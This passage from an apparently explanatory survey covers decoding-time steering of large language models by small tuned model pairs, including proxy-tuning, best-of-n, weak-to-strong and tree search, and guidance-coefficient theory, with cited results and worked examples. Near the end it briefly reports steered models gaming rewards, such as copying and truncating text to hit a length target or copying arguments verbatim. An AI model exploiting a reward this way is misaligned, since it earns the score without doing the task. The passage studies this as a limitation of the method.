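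Xiao and colleagues also found that the expert with the better score isn't always the better guide. They trained two 2B experts on spatial reasoning, one by imitating worked examples and one by reinforcement learning. On their own, the imitation expert scored 61.0% and the reinforcement learning expert 58.4%. But a 7B model that scored 62.7% by itself scored 62.5% when steered by the imitation expert and 66.3% when steered by the reinforcement learning expert. An expert's own score reflects everything the small model can do, whereas the large model receives only the change that tuning made. Some changes don't help the large model, such as fixing mistakes it doesn't make.

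*LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable comparison for preferences. Its guide is a single 7B model, the "doctor". The software multiplies the doctor's log-probabilities by 0.8 and adds them to the large model's. Like GenARM, the method does not subtract a reference model's log-probabilities.

The method's novelty is in how it trains the doctor. It first estimates which tokens in each response matter by prompting one model to act as a thorough assistant and then as a lazy one that loses points for being helpful. Tokens whose log-probabilities differ most between the two roles count as important. These tokens receive a positive reward in preferred responses and a negative one in rejected responses, and all other tokens receive none. Training then fits the doctor to these token rewards over every span of consecutive tokens in a response.

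With guidance from the doctor, the 70B Tulu 2 model won 82.5% of comparisons against the 7B version that had only supervised fine-tuning, after a correction for length. The 70B model tuned directly with DPO won 82.0%. The difference is too small to show that steering is better, but steering with a 7B guide did about as well as direct tuning on this test. In a separate test with 7B LLaMA models, GPT-4o judged responses to 300 prompts, and those guided by the doctor scored 61.0% against DPO's, counting ties as half.

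The weak opponent in the 70B test may have helped LLMdoctor. GenARM closed more of the gap to DPO against that same opponent than against GPT-4, and LLMdoctor's advantage might also shrink against a stronger one. The Tulu 2 models date from 2023 as well, so the result is limited evidence about today's models, whose tuning is far more elaborate.

### When the combination does worse than its parts

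The first clear sign of a problem came in programming tests, where Liu and colleagues used Code Llama 7B, a version of Llama 2 with extensive further training on code, as the expert and the plain Llama 2 7B model as the reference. The scores below estimate how often at least one of ten attempts solves a problem.

| Benchmark | 7B expert alone | Steered 13B | Steered 70B | Directly trained 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
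| CodexEval | 68.9 | 65.7 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| DS-1000 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

Steering beat the expert in only one of four cases, even though it involved a much larger model. This is because steering is equivalent to adding the difference between a large and a small general-purpose model's scores to the expert's scores. General pretraining at a larger scale adds little to a model that has already learned a great deal of code, and it can pull the model back towards ordinary text.

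A proxy-tuned model can also do worse than the small tuned model alone on simpler tasks. In *CPT* (2024), a proxy-tuned 13B Llama model scored below the tuned 7B model by 1.80 points on common-sense questions, 2.31 points on judging whether sentences are grammatical and 0.77 points on recognising paraphrases.

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CPT*, the published version of that work, attribute the problem to a mismatch between training and use. Ordinary training optimizes the expert on its own, but at test time only its sum with the two other models matters. They therefore include the frozen large model and the frozen reference during training, so that the expert learns to make the sum correct. This improved results across their datasets. However, training now requires the large model's outputs, and an expert trained to complement one large model may not suit the next, so the small pair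 loses some of the reusability that made it attractive.

*Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning*, from the 2026 ICLR conference, reports a more surprising failure. When the large and small models differ widely in what they learned from pretraining, proxy-tuning can do worse than either model used alone. Simple arithmetic shows how that is possible. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the models give the correct one these probabilities:

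| Model | Probability of the correct answer | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Expert | 0.70 | 2.33 |
| Reference | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| Guided, α = 1 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The large model and the expert both rank the correct answer first, but their combination ranks the wrong one first, because the guided odds for the correct answer are 1.50 × 2.33 / 4.00, or about 0.87. Tuning made the small model slightly less confident in an answer it already got right, and steering applies that loss of confidence to the large model. If the large model had been as confident as the reference, the combination would still have ranked the correct answer first. The subtraction relies on the large model having learned whatever the small model had learned before tuning.

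The paper's remedy is to guide the small model's training with an intermediate model, without using the large model. On language modelling, topic classification and question answering, this raised accuracy by up to 5% over ordinary proxy-tuning and lowered perplexity by up to 6 points. A simpler precaution is to choose a pair from the same family as the large model, since their pretraining data probably overlap. Most of the successful experiments did this.

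### Why working token by token is an approximation

The theory of rewards requires multiplying the large model's probability of each complete response by exp(α s), then dividing by the total over every possible response. Software can't compute that total directly, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^450 sequences of 100 tokens. Mitchell and colleagues therefore normalise at each token instead, as does every method in this section. This usually gives a different distribution from normalising over whole responses.

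A small example shows the difference at α = 1. The large model starts with a or b, each with probability 0.5. After a, it continues with c (0.8) or d (0.2), and after b it always continues with e. The expert and the reference agree everywhere except after a, where the reference assigns c and d probabilities of 0.5 each and the expert assigns them 0.9 and 0.1. Tuning therefore multiplied the probability of c by 1.8 and that of d by 0.2.

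| Response | Large model | Expert ÷ reference | Reweighting whole responses | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then c | 0.40 | 1.8 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| a, then d | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| b, then e | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

When we reweight whole responses, the first token is a with probability 0.60, because a usually leads to the favoured continuation c. When we reweight token by token, that probability stays at 0.50. The expert and the reference agree about the first token, so their log-ratio for it is zero, and the sum doesn't account for what the large model would write next. The rule strongly favours c after a, but by then half of the responses have already started with b.

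The exact next-token probability is proportional to

p_L(w) × exp(α s(w)) × F(w)

where F(w) is the average of exp(α × the log-ratio of the rest of the response) over all the ways the large model might continue after w. In the example, F is 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.48 for a, and 1 for b. The token-by-token rule leaves F out.

Leaving out F does no harm when the large model is the reference itself and α = 1. F is then the reference's average of p_E/p_A, which equals the sum of the expert's probabilities and is therefore always 1, so the rule reproduces the expert exactly. Errors appear when the large model continues differently from the reference, or when α moves away from 1. The value estimates in the previous section had the same problem, since the pair scored the opening "Yes" as if the small model would finish the reply.

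The error can also leave bad openings too likely. Suppose the large model followed a with d 80% of the time instead of 20%. Reweighting whole responses would lower the probability of a to 0.34, but the token-by-token rule would still leave it at 0.50. Steering can favour a better continuation once the response reaches that point, but it can't avoid an opening that makes a good continuation unlikely. The size of this error in real systems is hard to judge because the benchmark results above don't separate it from the pair's other weaknesses.

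### What steering requires

All three models need the same vocabulary, so that the same position in each list of scores refers to the same token. They don't have to belong to the same family, but models from different developers rarely share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* avoids this requirement by converting each model's predictions into predictions of single bytes, which allowed an OLMo 2 pair to steer Llama 3.1.

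The software also needs the large model's scores, preferably for the whole vocabulary, though a partial list can be enough. OpenAI's service returned only the 100 most likely tokens for GPT-3 Ada, and the *DExperts* pair still reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 52% to 11%. For GPT-3.5, the service returned only five tokens and couldn't continue a partly written response, so Liu and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. On questions about recent news, an expert that scored only 37.2% by itself raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. This test favoured the method, because the expert had been trained on articles retrieved for those questions.

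Adding the difference requires access to the large model's output probabilities, which Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) note in *KnowProxy* are often unavailable or unstable. Their method therefore drops the sum of scores. It prompts the large model to write out its knowledge and reasoning in ordinary text, then trains the small model on that text.

### Computing cost

Running two 7B models alongside the large one adds 14 billion weights to the computation at every step, which is more than a 13B model has and a fifth of what a 70B model has. The two models occupy about 28 GB of memory at the usual 16 bits per weight. When Liu and colleagues ran the three models one after another, steering a 13B model took about 2.4 times as long as running a directly tuned one, and steering a 70B model took about 1.5 times as long. A 512-token response at 70B took 88 seconds with steering and 56 seconds with the directly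 tuned model.

Most of this delay is avoidable, because the three models don't depend on one another within a step. In a pilot, Liu and colleagues ran them in parallel and nearly matched the speed of a directly tuned model, though with three GPUs instead of one. Xiao and colleagues built a more efficient version that splits the models across the same eight GPUs. With it, a steered 32B model took 501 seconds on a set of MathVision problems, compared with 451 seconds for a directly trained one. The standard software used by earlier steering methods took 19,133 seconds on the same set, about 38 times as long as the new version.

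Another way to save time is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them together. Checking is fast because a language model can score every token of an existing text in a single pass, whereas writing the same text takes one pass per token. Mitchell and colleagues adapted the technique to steering:

1. The expert writes a short block of tokens by itself.
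2. The large model and the reference each score the whole block in one pass.
3. The software computes the guided distribution at every position and samples from it, using the same random seed that the expert used there.
4. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, replaces the token at that point with the guided sample, and has the expert draft a new block from there.

The shortcut produces the same output as ordinary steering. It works because the expert's and the guided model's predictions are similar for most tokens and differ sharply for only a few, such as the number in a sentence about calories.

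With a 7B pair steering the 70B Llama 2 model on the Reddit questions, speculative decoding raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second. Blocks of eight tokens worked best. Blocks of 16 were slightly slower, presumably because a disagreement early in a long block wastes the rest of the draft. Ordinary sampling from a 70B model alone ran at 9.3 tokens per second, but a directly tuned 70B model could also use speculative decoding and would have no reference model to run.

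## Choosing among the large model's own continuations

Adding the log-ratio to the large model's scores changes the probability of every token, but the same pair of small models can also steer the large model without changing any probabilities. The large model writes several continuations as usual, and the software keeps the one with the highest log-ratio. In the simplest version, best-of-n sampling, the large model writes n complete responses and the user sees only the selected one.

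One advantage of selection is that it scores each opening together with what the large model wrote after it. In the earlier example with openings a and b, adding the log-ratio token by token left the probability of a at 0.50, even though a usually led to the best response, "a, then c". The large model writes that response 40% of the time, and best-of-2 returns it if it appears in either sample, so its probability rises to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 and the probability of a rises to 0.65. If the large model instead followed a with d 80% of the time, best-of-2 would lower the probability of a to 0.35.

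Selection also depends only on how the log-ratio ranks the candidates. Doubling every log-ratio doesn't change which candidate is selected, so a user can adopt a new pair without knowing the scale of its log-ratios.

### Searching in chunks

Best-of-n wastes computation on responses that go wrong early, because it finishes all of them before discarding any. Weak-to-strong search, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead selects among partial responses during generation. It has three settings: the number of partial responses to keep (W), the number of continuations to sample for each (K) and the length of each continuation in tokens (L).

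1. The search starts with W copies of the prompt.
2. The large model writes K continuations of L tokens for each kept text, which gives WK candidates.
3. The small pair computes the log-ratio of each candidate over the whole response so far, not just the newest chunk.
4. The software keeps the W candidates with the highest log-ratios and discards the rest.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until all W texts are complete, and the software returns the one with the highest log-ratio.

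Step 3 treats the log-ratio of an unfinished text as an estimate of how good the finished text will be, a property described earlier for an optimal expert.

With W = 1 and a single chunk of unlimited length, the procedure is best-of-n sampling with n = K. At the other extreme, when L = 1 and K covers the entire vocabulary, the search considers every possible next token regardless of its probability under the large model, so the large model has no influence.

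This method has no α. Using more candidates or shorter chunks strengthens the steering but requires extra computation, whereas raising α does not. With W = 4 and K = 4, the large model writes sixteen continuations for every chunk of the final response. Zhou and colleagues warn that strong steering of this kind can also lead to over-optimisation.

The best settings depend on the task. With WK fixed at 16, Zhou and colleagues got the most positive film reviews by keeping one text and sampling sixteen short continuations of it. For summaries, keeping eight texts with two continuations each worked better, as did using chunks of intermediate length. Keeping alternatives presumably helps because a summary that starts well can still turn out badly.

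### How far selection can move the large model

Best-of-n selects among the large model's own responses, so it can't produce anything that model would never write. A response can be selected only if it appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its original probability. Best-of-16 therefore can't make any response more than 16 times as likely. Adding the log-ratio has no such limit, and at α = 2, a log-ratio of 5 multiplies a token's weight by about 22,000.

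This limit also gives some protection against flaws in the pair. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, the chance of finding a response that exploits a flaw depends on how often the original model writes such responses and on the number of samples. If one response in 10,000 exploits the flaw, best-of-16 has about a 0.16% chance of sampling one.

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the large model has a limit too:

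KL(best-of-n ‖ p_L) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

This follows from arranging all possible responses along a line from 0 to 1 in increasing order of log-ratio, with each response taking up a length equal to its probability. Sampling a response is then the same as picking a uniformly random point on the line, and best-of-n picks the rightmost of n such points. The rightmost point has density n v^(n−1) at position v, and the KL divergence of that density from the uniform density is log n − (n − 1)/n. Grouping points into responses cannot increase the divergence.

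| n | Highest possible KL divergence | Highest possible win rate against one ordinary sample |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

The win rates, which can't exceed n/(n + 1), count a response as better if its log-ratio is higher, so people's preferences may be quite different. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved both this limit and that the KL formula is an upper limit. Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. It is nearly exact when the large model has many possible responses, each with a tiny probability, but it can be far too high for a question with few likely answers, such as "What is the capital of France?"

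Selecting in chunks loosens the bound on divergence. For W = 1, Beirami and colleagues prove that it multiplies the bound by the average number of chunks. With four candidates and a 300-token response, the bound is 0.64 for complete responses, 6.4 for 30-token chunks and 38 for 5-token chunks. The actual divergence may be much smaller, but short chunks clearly lose much of the protection that best-of-n provides.

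### Steering models with a different vocabulary

Selection doesn't require a shared vocabulary, because the small pair only scores finished pieces of text. If the vocabularies differ, the software converts the large model's tokens into text and splits that text into the small models' tokens.

The software doesn't need the large model's probabilities either, so the method works with commercial models that return only text. Zhou and colleagues used it on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with chunks of 100 tokens. Shorter chunks would have been expensive because the service reprocessed the whole text at every call.

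### Comparison with adding the log-ratio

Zhou and colleagues' main test used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo judged each response against one of its own, and the benchmark corrected the win rates for the judge's preference for long answers. One of their small pairs was Zephyr 7B, which won 13.2% of comparisons on its own, and its version before preference tuning, which won 7.5%. The table shows win rates with this pair. Best-of-n and search used the same number of candidates, 16 for the 7B and 8B models and 4 for the others.

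| Large model | Unsteered | Adding the log-ratio | Best-of-n | Weak-to-strong search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.1% | 9.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2% | 15.5% | 17.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9% | not possible | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4% | not possible | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0% | not possible | 19.6% | 20.1% |

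The gains are only a few points but consistent. A second pair, based on Tulu 2 7B, won only 9.5% and 9.0% by itself, yet search with it again improved all five models and beat best-of-n every time. The gains appear to depend on the pair's scores, since ordinary beam search without a pair made little difference, raising Llama 3 70B only from 34.4% to 34.9%.

The comparison between search and adding the log-ratio is less convincing. Zhou and colleagues tried α values of about 0.67, 1, 2 and 4, and for the Zephyr pair they report the result at α = 4, which is worse than no steering. Since α = 0 reproduces the unsteered model, a small enough α would have scored close to it at worst. With the Tulu pair at α = 1, adding the log-ratio raised Llama 2 70B's score slightly, to 16.6%, against 19.0% for search. But two separate reward models scored the responses from adding the log-ratio slightly higher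 than those from search. Search also had the advantage of choosing among four candidates at each step, while adding the log-ratio produced a single response.

In one of the simpler tests, Zhou and colleagues tuned a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters to write positive film reviews and used it to steer larger GPT-2 models. Adding the log-ratio at α = 4 did better than search, perhaps because changing a review's tone often only requires changing individual words, such as "hate" to "love". Search was clearly better for summaries, where whole passages have to change.

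### Searching a tree

Weak-to-strong search can't return to a text it has discarded. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, therefore store every unfinished text in a tree and let the search go back to any of them. They use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. At each round, the software moves down the tree by choosing the branch with the highest value of

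R + c × P × √N_parent / (1 + N) × (1 + wH)

R is the highest log-ratio found along that branch so far. The rest is an exploration bonus, which is larger if the large model considers the branch likely (P), if the search has rarely visited it (N), or if the large model's next-token distribution has high entropy (H). The constants c and w set the size of the bonus. When the search reaches the end of a branch, the large model generates K new chunks there, and the small pair scores them. After a fixed number of rounds, the search returns the best complete response it found. The scale of the log-ratio matters again here, because R is added to a bonus that doesn't scale with it.

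Ding and colleagues steered larger models with a GPT-2 pair and scored the results with separate reward models. On summaries, Llama 3 8B scored 1.57 unsteered, 1.43 with best-of-16, 1.89 with weak-to-strong search and 2.19 with the tree. On film reviews, tuning the large model directly with DPO scored higher than the tree for four of five models, usually by a small margin.

The advantage was less consistent on general instructions. With a pair of 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, tree search scored best in 12 of 16 comparisons, which covered eight large models and two reward models. Weak-to-strong search scored best in the other four, all on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. With an even smaller pair, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, tree search lowered the score of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct from 1.45 to 1.14 on one reward model and from 1.12 to 1.04 on the other. A more thorough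 search doesn't help when the small pair is unreliable at evaluating text from a model that is already well tuned.

### Letting the large model filter the small one's text

In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) reverse the roles. The expert writes a few tokens, and the large model decides which to keep. For each token w, the software computes p_L(w) / p_A(w), the large model's probability divided by the reference's. It always keeps the token if this ratio is at least 1, and otherwise keeps it with a probability equal to the ratio. After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to

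p_E(w) × ( p_L(w) / p_A(w) − 1 )

counting only tokens for which this is positive.

In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, the expert drafts "Sydney" 57% of the time. The large model gives "Sydney" 0.42 times the probability that the reference does, so the software keeps it 42% of the time. When it rejects "Sydney", it substitutes "Canberra", the only word to which the large model gives a higher probability than the reference does. "Canberra" ends up with a probability of 0.71, the same as when the software added the log-ratio at α = 1.

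This method therefore samples from roughly the same guided distribution, but faster, rather than selecting the best candidate. It needs a shared vocabulary. Li and colleagues prove that the match is exact, but their proof assumes that p_E × p_L / p_A sums to 1 over the vocabulary. The sum is 1 in the Canberra example but not in general. In the earlier case where the large model, expert and reference gave the correct answer probabilities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, it is 1.13. The procedure would choose the correct answer 53% of the time in that case, compared with 47% when adding the log-ratio.

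The experiments used small models with 125 to 500 million parameters and prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the average score from a separate 7B reward model and the time per response.

| Large model | Ordinary sampling | Standard speculative sampling | Best-of-n | Reward-shifted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.63 (6.5 s) | 5.74 (7.6 s) | 6.37 (58.0 s, n = 10) | 6.14 (10.7 s) |
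| OPT 6.7B | 3.21 (5.5 s) | 2.00 (3.1 s) | 3.28 (22.7 s, n = 5) | 3.88 (7.8 s) |
| OPT 13B | 3.13 (9.5 s) | 3.85 (14.9 s) | 3.49 (69.4 s, n = 5) | 4.06 (13.6 s) |

The method is 2.9 to 5.4 times faster than best-of-n, but its quality gains on the OPT models are doubtful. Standard speculative sampling should give the same quality as ordinary sampling, because it reproduces the large model's distribution exactly. Yet it scored 1.21 lower than ordinary sampling on one OPT model and 0.72 higher on the other, so differences of this size from a single run can't be trusted. The Llama 3 result looks more solid, but it is unclear what produced the gain, because the tuned small model's implicit reward ranked only 43% of response pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing.

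### What selection does to variety

Selecting one winner per prompt makes repeated answers more alike, to a degree that depends on what the candidates have in common. Suppose the large model has 1,000 equally likely responses to a prompt, and the pair ranks them without ties. The KL bound then guarantees that the winners of best-of-16 have at least as much entropy as 160 equally likely responses.

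The loss is much worse if the large model has only two equally likely answers. The less favoured answer is chosen only when all n samples are that answer, so its share falls from 50% to 6% at n = 4 and to about 1 in 65,000 at n = 16. Beirami and colleagues use this case to show that the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, even as one of the answers disappears. The same arithmetic applies to any trait that half of the responses share, such as opening with a compliment. If the pair always ranks responses with that trait higher, nearly every chosen response will have it, although the wording may still vary.

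The KL divergence in the opposite direction is more sensitive to answers that disappear. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), its upper bound is n − 1 − log n, which is 1.6 at n = 4, 12.2 at n = 16 and 58.8 at n = 64.

Measurements of diversity are scarce, since the win rates and reward scores above don't measure how much repeated answers differ. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that best-of-2 didn't reduce the variety of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary across a whole set of prompts. The number of different words divided by the total number of words rose slightly, from 0.100 to 0.103 in one setting and from 0.103 to 0.106 in another. The paper argues that this is the variety users experience. That may be true for someone who asks many different questions, but not for someone who sends the same prompt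 ten times to get ten ideas. Two candidates are also too few to show much loss of variety.

A search that keeps W texts can still lose variety, because all W survivors can be continuations of the same earlier text. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes this collapse as typical when beam search maximises a token-level reward, and finds that adding beams doesn't always improve the result. Beam search became more stable when the method applied the reward only where the next token was uncertain.

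Selection also works less well when the candidates are too similar, since choosing among sixteen nearly identical responses achieves little. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains theoretically why more varied candidates improve best-of-n, and supports this with tests on reasoning, mathematics and code in which varying the prompts made the candidates differ more.

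## What the guidance coefficient controls

The guidance coefficient α and the KL penalty β both control how far the model moves from its starting point to increase reward, α during generation and β during training. A developer can strengthen the effect by raising α when steering, or by lowering β and training again. If training always reached its optimum, the two methods would produce the same model.

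### Changing the penalty without retraining

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, proved the equivalence for a model steered by its own tuned version, so that the large model and the reference are the same. They call the method DeRa, and write λ for α. The proof starts from the optimal expert at penalty β:

p_E(y) ∝ p_A(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Its log-ratio is r/β plus a constant. Multiplying the log-ratio by α and applying it to the reference gives

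p_A(y) × ( p_E(y) / p_A(y) )^α ∝ p_A(y) exp(α r(y)/β) = p_A(y) exp( r(y) / (β/α) )

The last expression is the optimal model for penalty β/α, and the constant drops out.

In the earlier example with three replies to a request for help, applying the β = 1 expert's log-ratio at α = 2 gives the replies probabilities of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, the same as training at β = 0.5.

A developer can therefore train one model and try other penalties by changing α. Because DeRa runs two models for every token, the paper suggests using it to find a good penalty strength and then retraining once at that value. *DeRaDiff*, from 2026, applies the idea to diffusion models, which generate images.

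The proof applies to whole responses, and token-by-token steering matches it exactly only at α = 0 and α = 1. It also assumes that training reaches the optimum, but Kruzhilov's models barely changed when trained at very small values of β. Steering at a large α may therefore change the responses more than training at β/α would in practice.

### What changes with a smaller pair

When the pair is smaller than the large model, the guided distribution is the one that maximises

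average of s − (1/α) × KL(p ‖ p_L)

Dymetman (2026) derives this result in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, using little more than the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Multiplying the expression by β gives the usual training objective, with βs as the reward and β/α as the penalty coefficient. The target is therefore what the large model would become if it were perfectly tuned on the small pair's implicit reward.

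Raising α moves the large model's output closer to what the small pair rewards, but it can't correct the pair's mistakes. Tuning the large model directly on the same human comparisons would give it a different target, because it would form its own estimate of what people want, probably a better one.

A smaller pair also makes the guided distribution harder to check, because there is usually no trained model that it should match at any α above zero. When the pair is the same size as the frozen model, α = 1 reproduces the expert, so a developer can compare the output with the expert's.

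The same conversion between penalties still applies. A pair trained at penalty β_S imitates training the large model at penalty β_L when α = β_S/β_L. For example, a pair trained at 0.1 and applied at α = 2 imitates a penalty of 0.05. *Drift* (2025) writes the multiplier as 1/β, which agrees with this formula if β_S = 1. Since training can stop before a real pair reaches its optimum, the formula gives only a starting value for α.

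### Below 1 and above 1

For a model steered by its own tuned version, the sum of logits simplifies to

(1 − α) z_A + α z_E

Between α = 0 and α = 1, each combined logit is a weighted average of the reference's and the expert's logits, so it lies between them. Researchers call this interpolation. Above 1, the reference's weight is negative and the combined logit falls outside that range, which is extrapolation. A token with a logit of 2 in the reference and 3 in the expert gets 2.5 at α = 0.5 and 7 at α = 5.

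The same distinction applies to a smaller pair, where α above 1 changes the large model more than tuning changed the small one. Extrapolation assumes that the direction of tuning is still good past the point where training stopped. The expert's own performance is no evidence for that, because training did not move the expert that far.

Larger values of α also amplify errors in the log-ratio. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026), a paper about training robots, proves a general bound that applies here. If every log-ratio is within ε of its correct value, the probability of any response is wrong by a factor of at most exp(2αε). For ε = 0.1, this maximum factor is 1.2 at α = 1 and 7.4 at α = 10. ε can be large for a long response, because small errors on many tokens can add up.

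### Diminishing returns from a perfect log-ratio

Suppose that the log-ratio has no errors and measures exactly what people want. Raising α still brings smaller and smaller gains in the end. To see why, let m be the average log-ratio under the guided distribution. The log-probability of a token w is

log p_α(w) = log p_L(w) + α s(w) − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The slope of log Z as α increases is m, so the slope of log p_α(w) is s(w) − m. A token gains probability while its log-ratio is above the current average, and loses probability once the average has overtaken it. Averaging over all tokens gives two identities:

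slope of m = variance of s under p_α

slope of KL(p_α ‖ p_L) = α × variance of s under p_α

The second follows from the first because the KL divergence equals αm − log Z. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* contains a short proof of both. Since a variance can't be negative, neither the average log-ratio nor the KL divergence falls as α rises. The average also can't exceed the largest log-ratio, so its gains must eventually shrink toward zero.

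Take a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Token | Large model | Reference | Expert | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.21 | −0.13 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.39 |

The next table shows the guided distribution at five strengths. The KL divergence is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| α | A | B | C | D | Average log-ratio | Variance | KL from large model |
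|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.27 | 0.005 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.11 | 1.87 |
| 8 | <0.001 | 0.02 | <0.001 | 0.98 | 1.37 | 0.01 | 2.85 |

Raising α from 0 to 1 increases the average log-ratio by 0.51 and the KL divergence by 0.26 nats. Raising it from 4 to 8 increases the average log-ratio by only 0.18 but the KL divergence by 0.97 nats. No matter how large α gets, the average log-ratio can't exceed D's log-ratio of 1.39, and the KL divergence can't exceed −log 0.05, or 3.00 nats.

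Tuning doubled token B's probability in the small model, and steering at first makes B the most likely token. Its probability peaks at about 0.55 near α = 1.6, where the average log-ratio equals B's log-ratio of 0.69, and then falls as D overtakes it. The expert gives D a probability of only 0.04. The log-ratio measures how much tuning raised a token's probability, not how likely the token became, so strong guidance can concentrate probability on a token the expert would rarely produce.

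The variance in the table rises slightly before it falls. It peaks at about 0.53 near α = 0.5, because moving probability from A to B and D at first makes the log-ratio more varied. The gain from each step in α therefore doesn't have to shrink from the start. The gain per unit of KL divergence, however, always shrinks as α increases. Dividing the first identity by the second gives 1/α, whatever the tokens and their probabilities. At α = 1, a small further increase in α raises the average log-ratio by 1 per nat of KL divergence, compared with one-eighth per nat at α = 8.

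Dymetman proves that, of all distributions with a given average log-ratio, the guided one has the smallest KL divergence from the large model. For example, suppose the software wrote D automatically 35% of the time and otherwise sampled from the unchanged large model. The average log-ratio would be 0.43, the same as at α = 1, but the KL divergence would be 0.51 nats, twice that of the guided distribution.

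A second result limits the gain in terms of KL divergence alone. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves that the gain in average reward is at most √(2σ² × KL), where σ describes how widely the reward varies under the starting model. If a gain is already at this limit, doubling it takes at least four times the KL divergence. The proof assumes that extreme rewards are about as rare as under a bell curve, or rarer. In the four-token example, the gain is 0.51 against a limit of 0.75 at α = 1, and 1.46 against a limit of 2.48 at α = 8.

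At α = 1, the guided distribution is 0.26 nats from the large model, while the expert is 0.20 nats from the reference. The large model gives D five times the probability that the reference does, so the same log-ratio has a larger effect. "Full strength" can therefore move a large model either more or less than tuning moved the small one.

These figures are for a single token, and the divergences add up over a response. If the divergence were 0.26 nats at each of 20 tokens and zero at the rest, the total would be 5.2 nats. Best-of-n sampling would need nearly 500 candidates to reach that divergence.

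### How closely steering matches retraining

In 2024, Liu, Guo and colleagues compared DeRa with models they retrained at the corresponding penalties. Their experiments all steered a model with its own tuned version, so they tested the equivalence without the complications of using a smaller pair of models.

The simplest test used T5-small, an early Google language model, to summarise news articles. The reward was 0 if the summary's length fell in a narrow target range and −1 otherwise. Steered and retrained models earned similar rewards at each strength and wrote summaries of similar length. But PaLM 2, a larger Google model, rated the summaries lower as the reward rose. A model can earn full reward by copying the article and cutting it off at the right point.

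The next test used a more realistic reward, learned by a T5-Large model from human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. Liu, Guo and colleagues tuned a second T5-Large with a penalty of β = 0.1 and steered it at α = 0.5, 0.67, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which correspond to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. They used PaLM 2 to compare summaries of 1,000 posts. Steered models had similar win rates to models retrained with the corresponding penalties, even well above α = 1. With both methods, some settings equivalent to α above 1 beat the model tuned at β = 0.1, so the original penalty had been too strong.

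The results were less favourable when the team measured how often each model assigned a higher average log-probability per token to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected. Steered and retrained models agreed at small α, but the gap widened as α increased. The team attributes this to the token-by-token approximation becoming inaccurate under extrapolation. The retrained models may also have fallen short of their own optimum, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

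In the third task, PaLM 2 had to turn a list of arguments for and against a proposal into natural prose without adding any claims. The reward model checked only for added claims. With α near zero, PaLM 2 added claims that were not in the list, such as that student debt falls hardest on low-income borrowers. At α = 2, it wrote prose that was faithful to the list. At α = 5, it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray numbers and fragments of code.

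Copying earns the full reward because a copy adds nothing. The stray fragments are harder to explain as a way of earning reward and look more like damage from extrapolation. Both problems appeared without a weak small model, so neither is specific to small pairs. However, the paper shows only a few sample outputs for this task, and the reinforcement learning used only 60 training examples.

The most useful result for choosing a strength comes from Zephyr 7B, a chat model tuned with DPO at β = 0.1. Liu, Guo and colleagues steered it at values of α from 0 to 2 and scored the answers on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10. The score was about as high as it would go at α = 1, but α = 0.5 came close. They therefore retrained the model at β = 0.2:

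| Zephyr 7B | MT-Bench | Grade-school arithmetic | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | not reported | 36.5% | 43.6% |
| Tuned at β = 0.1 | 7.37 | 12.7% | 57.5% |
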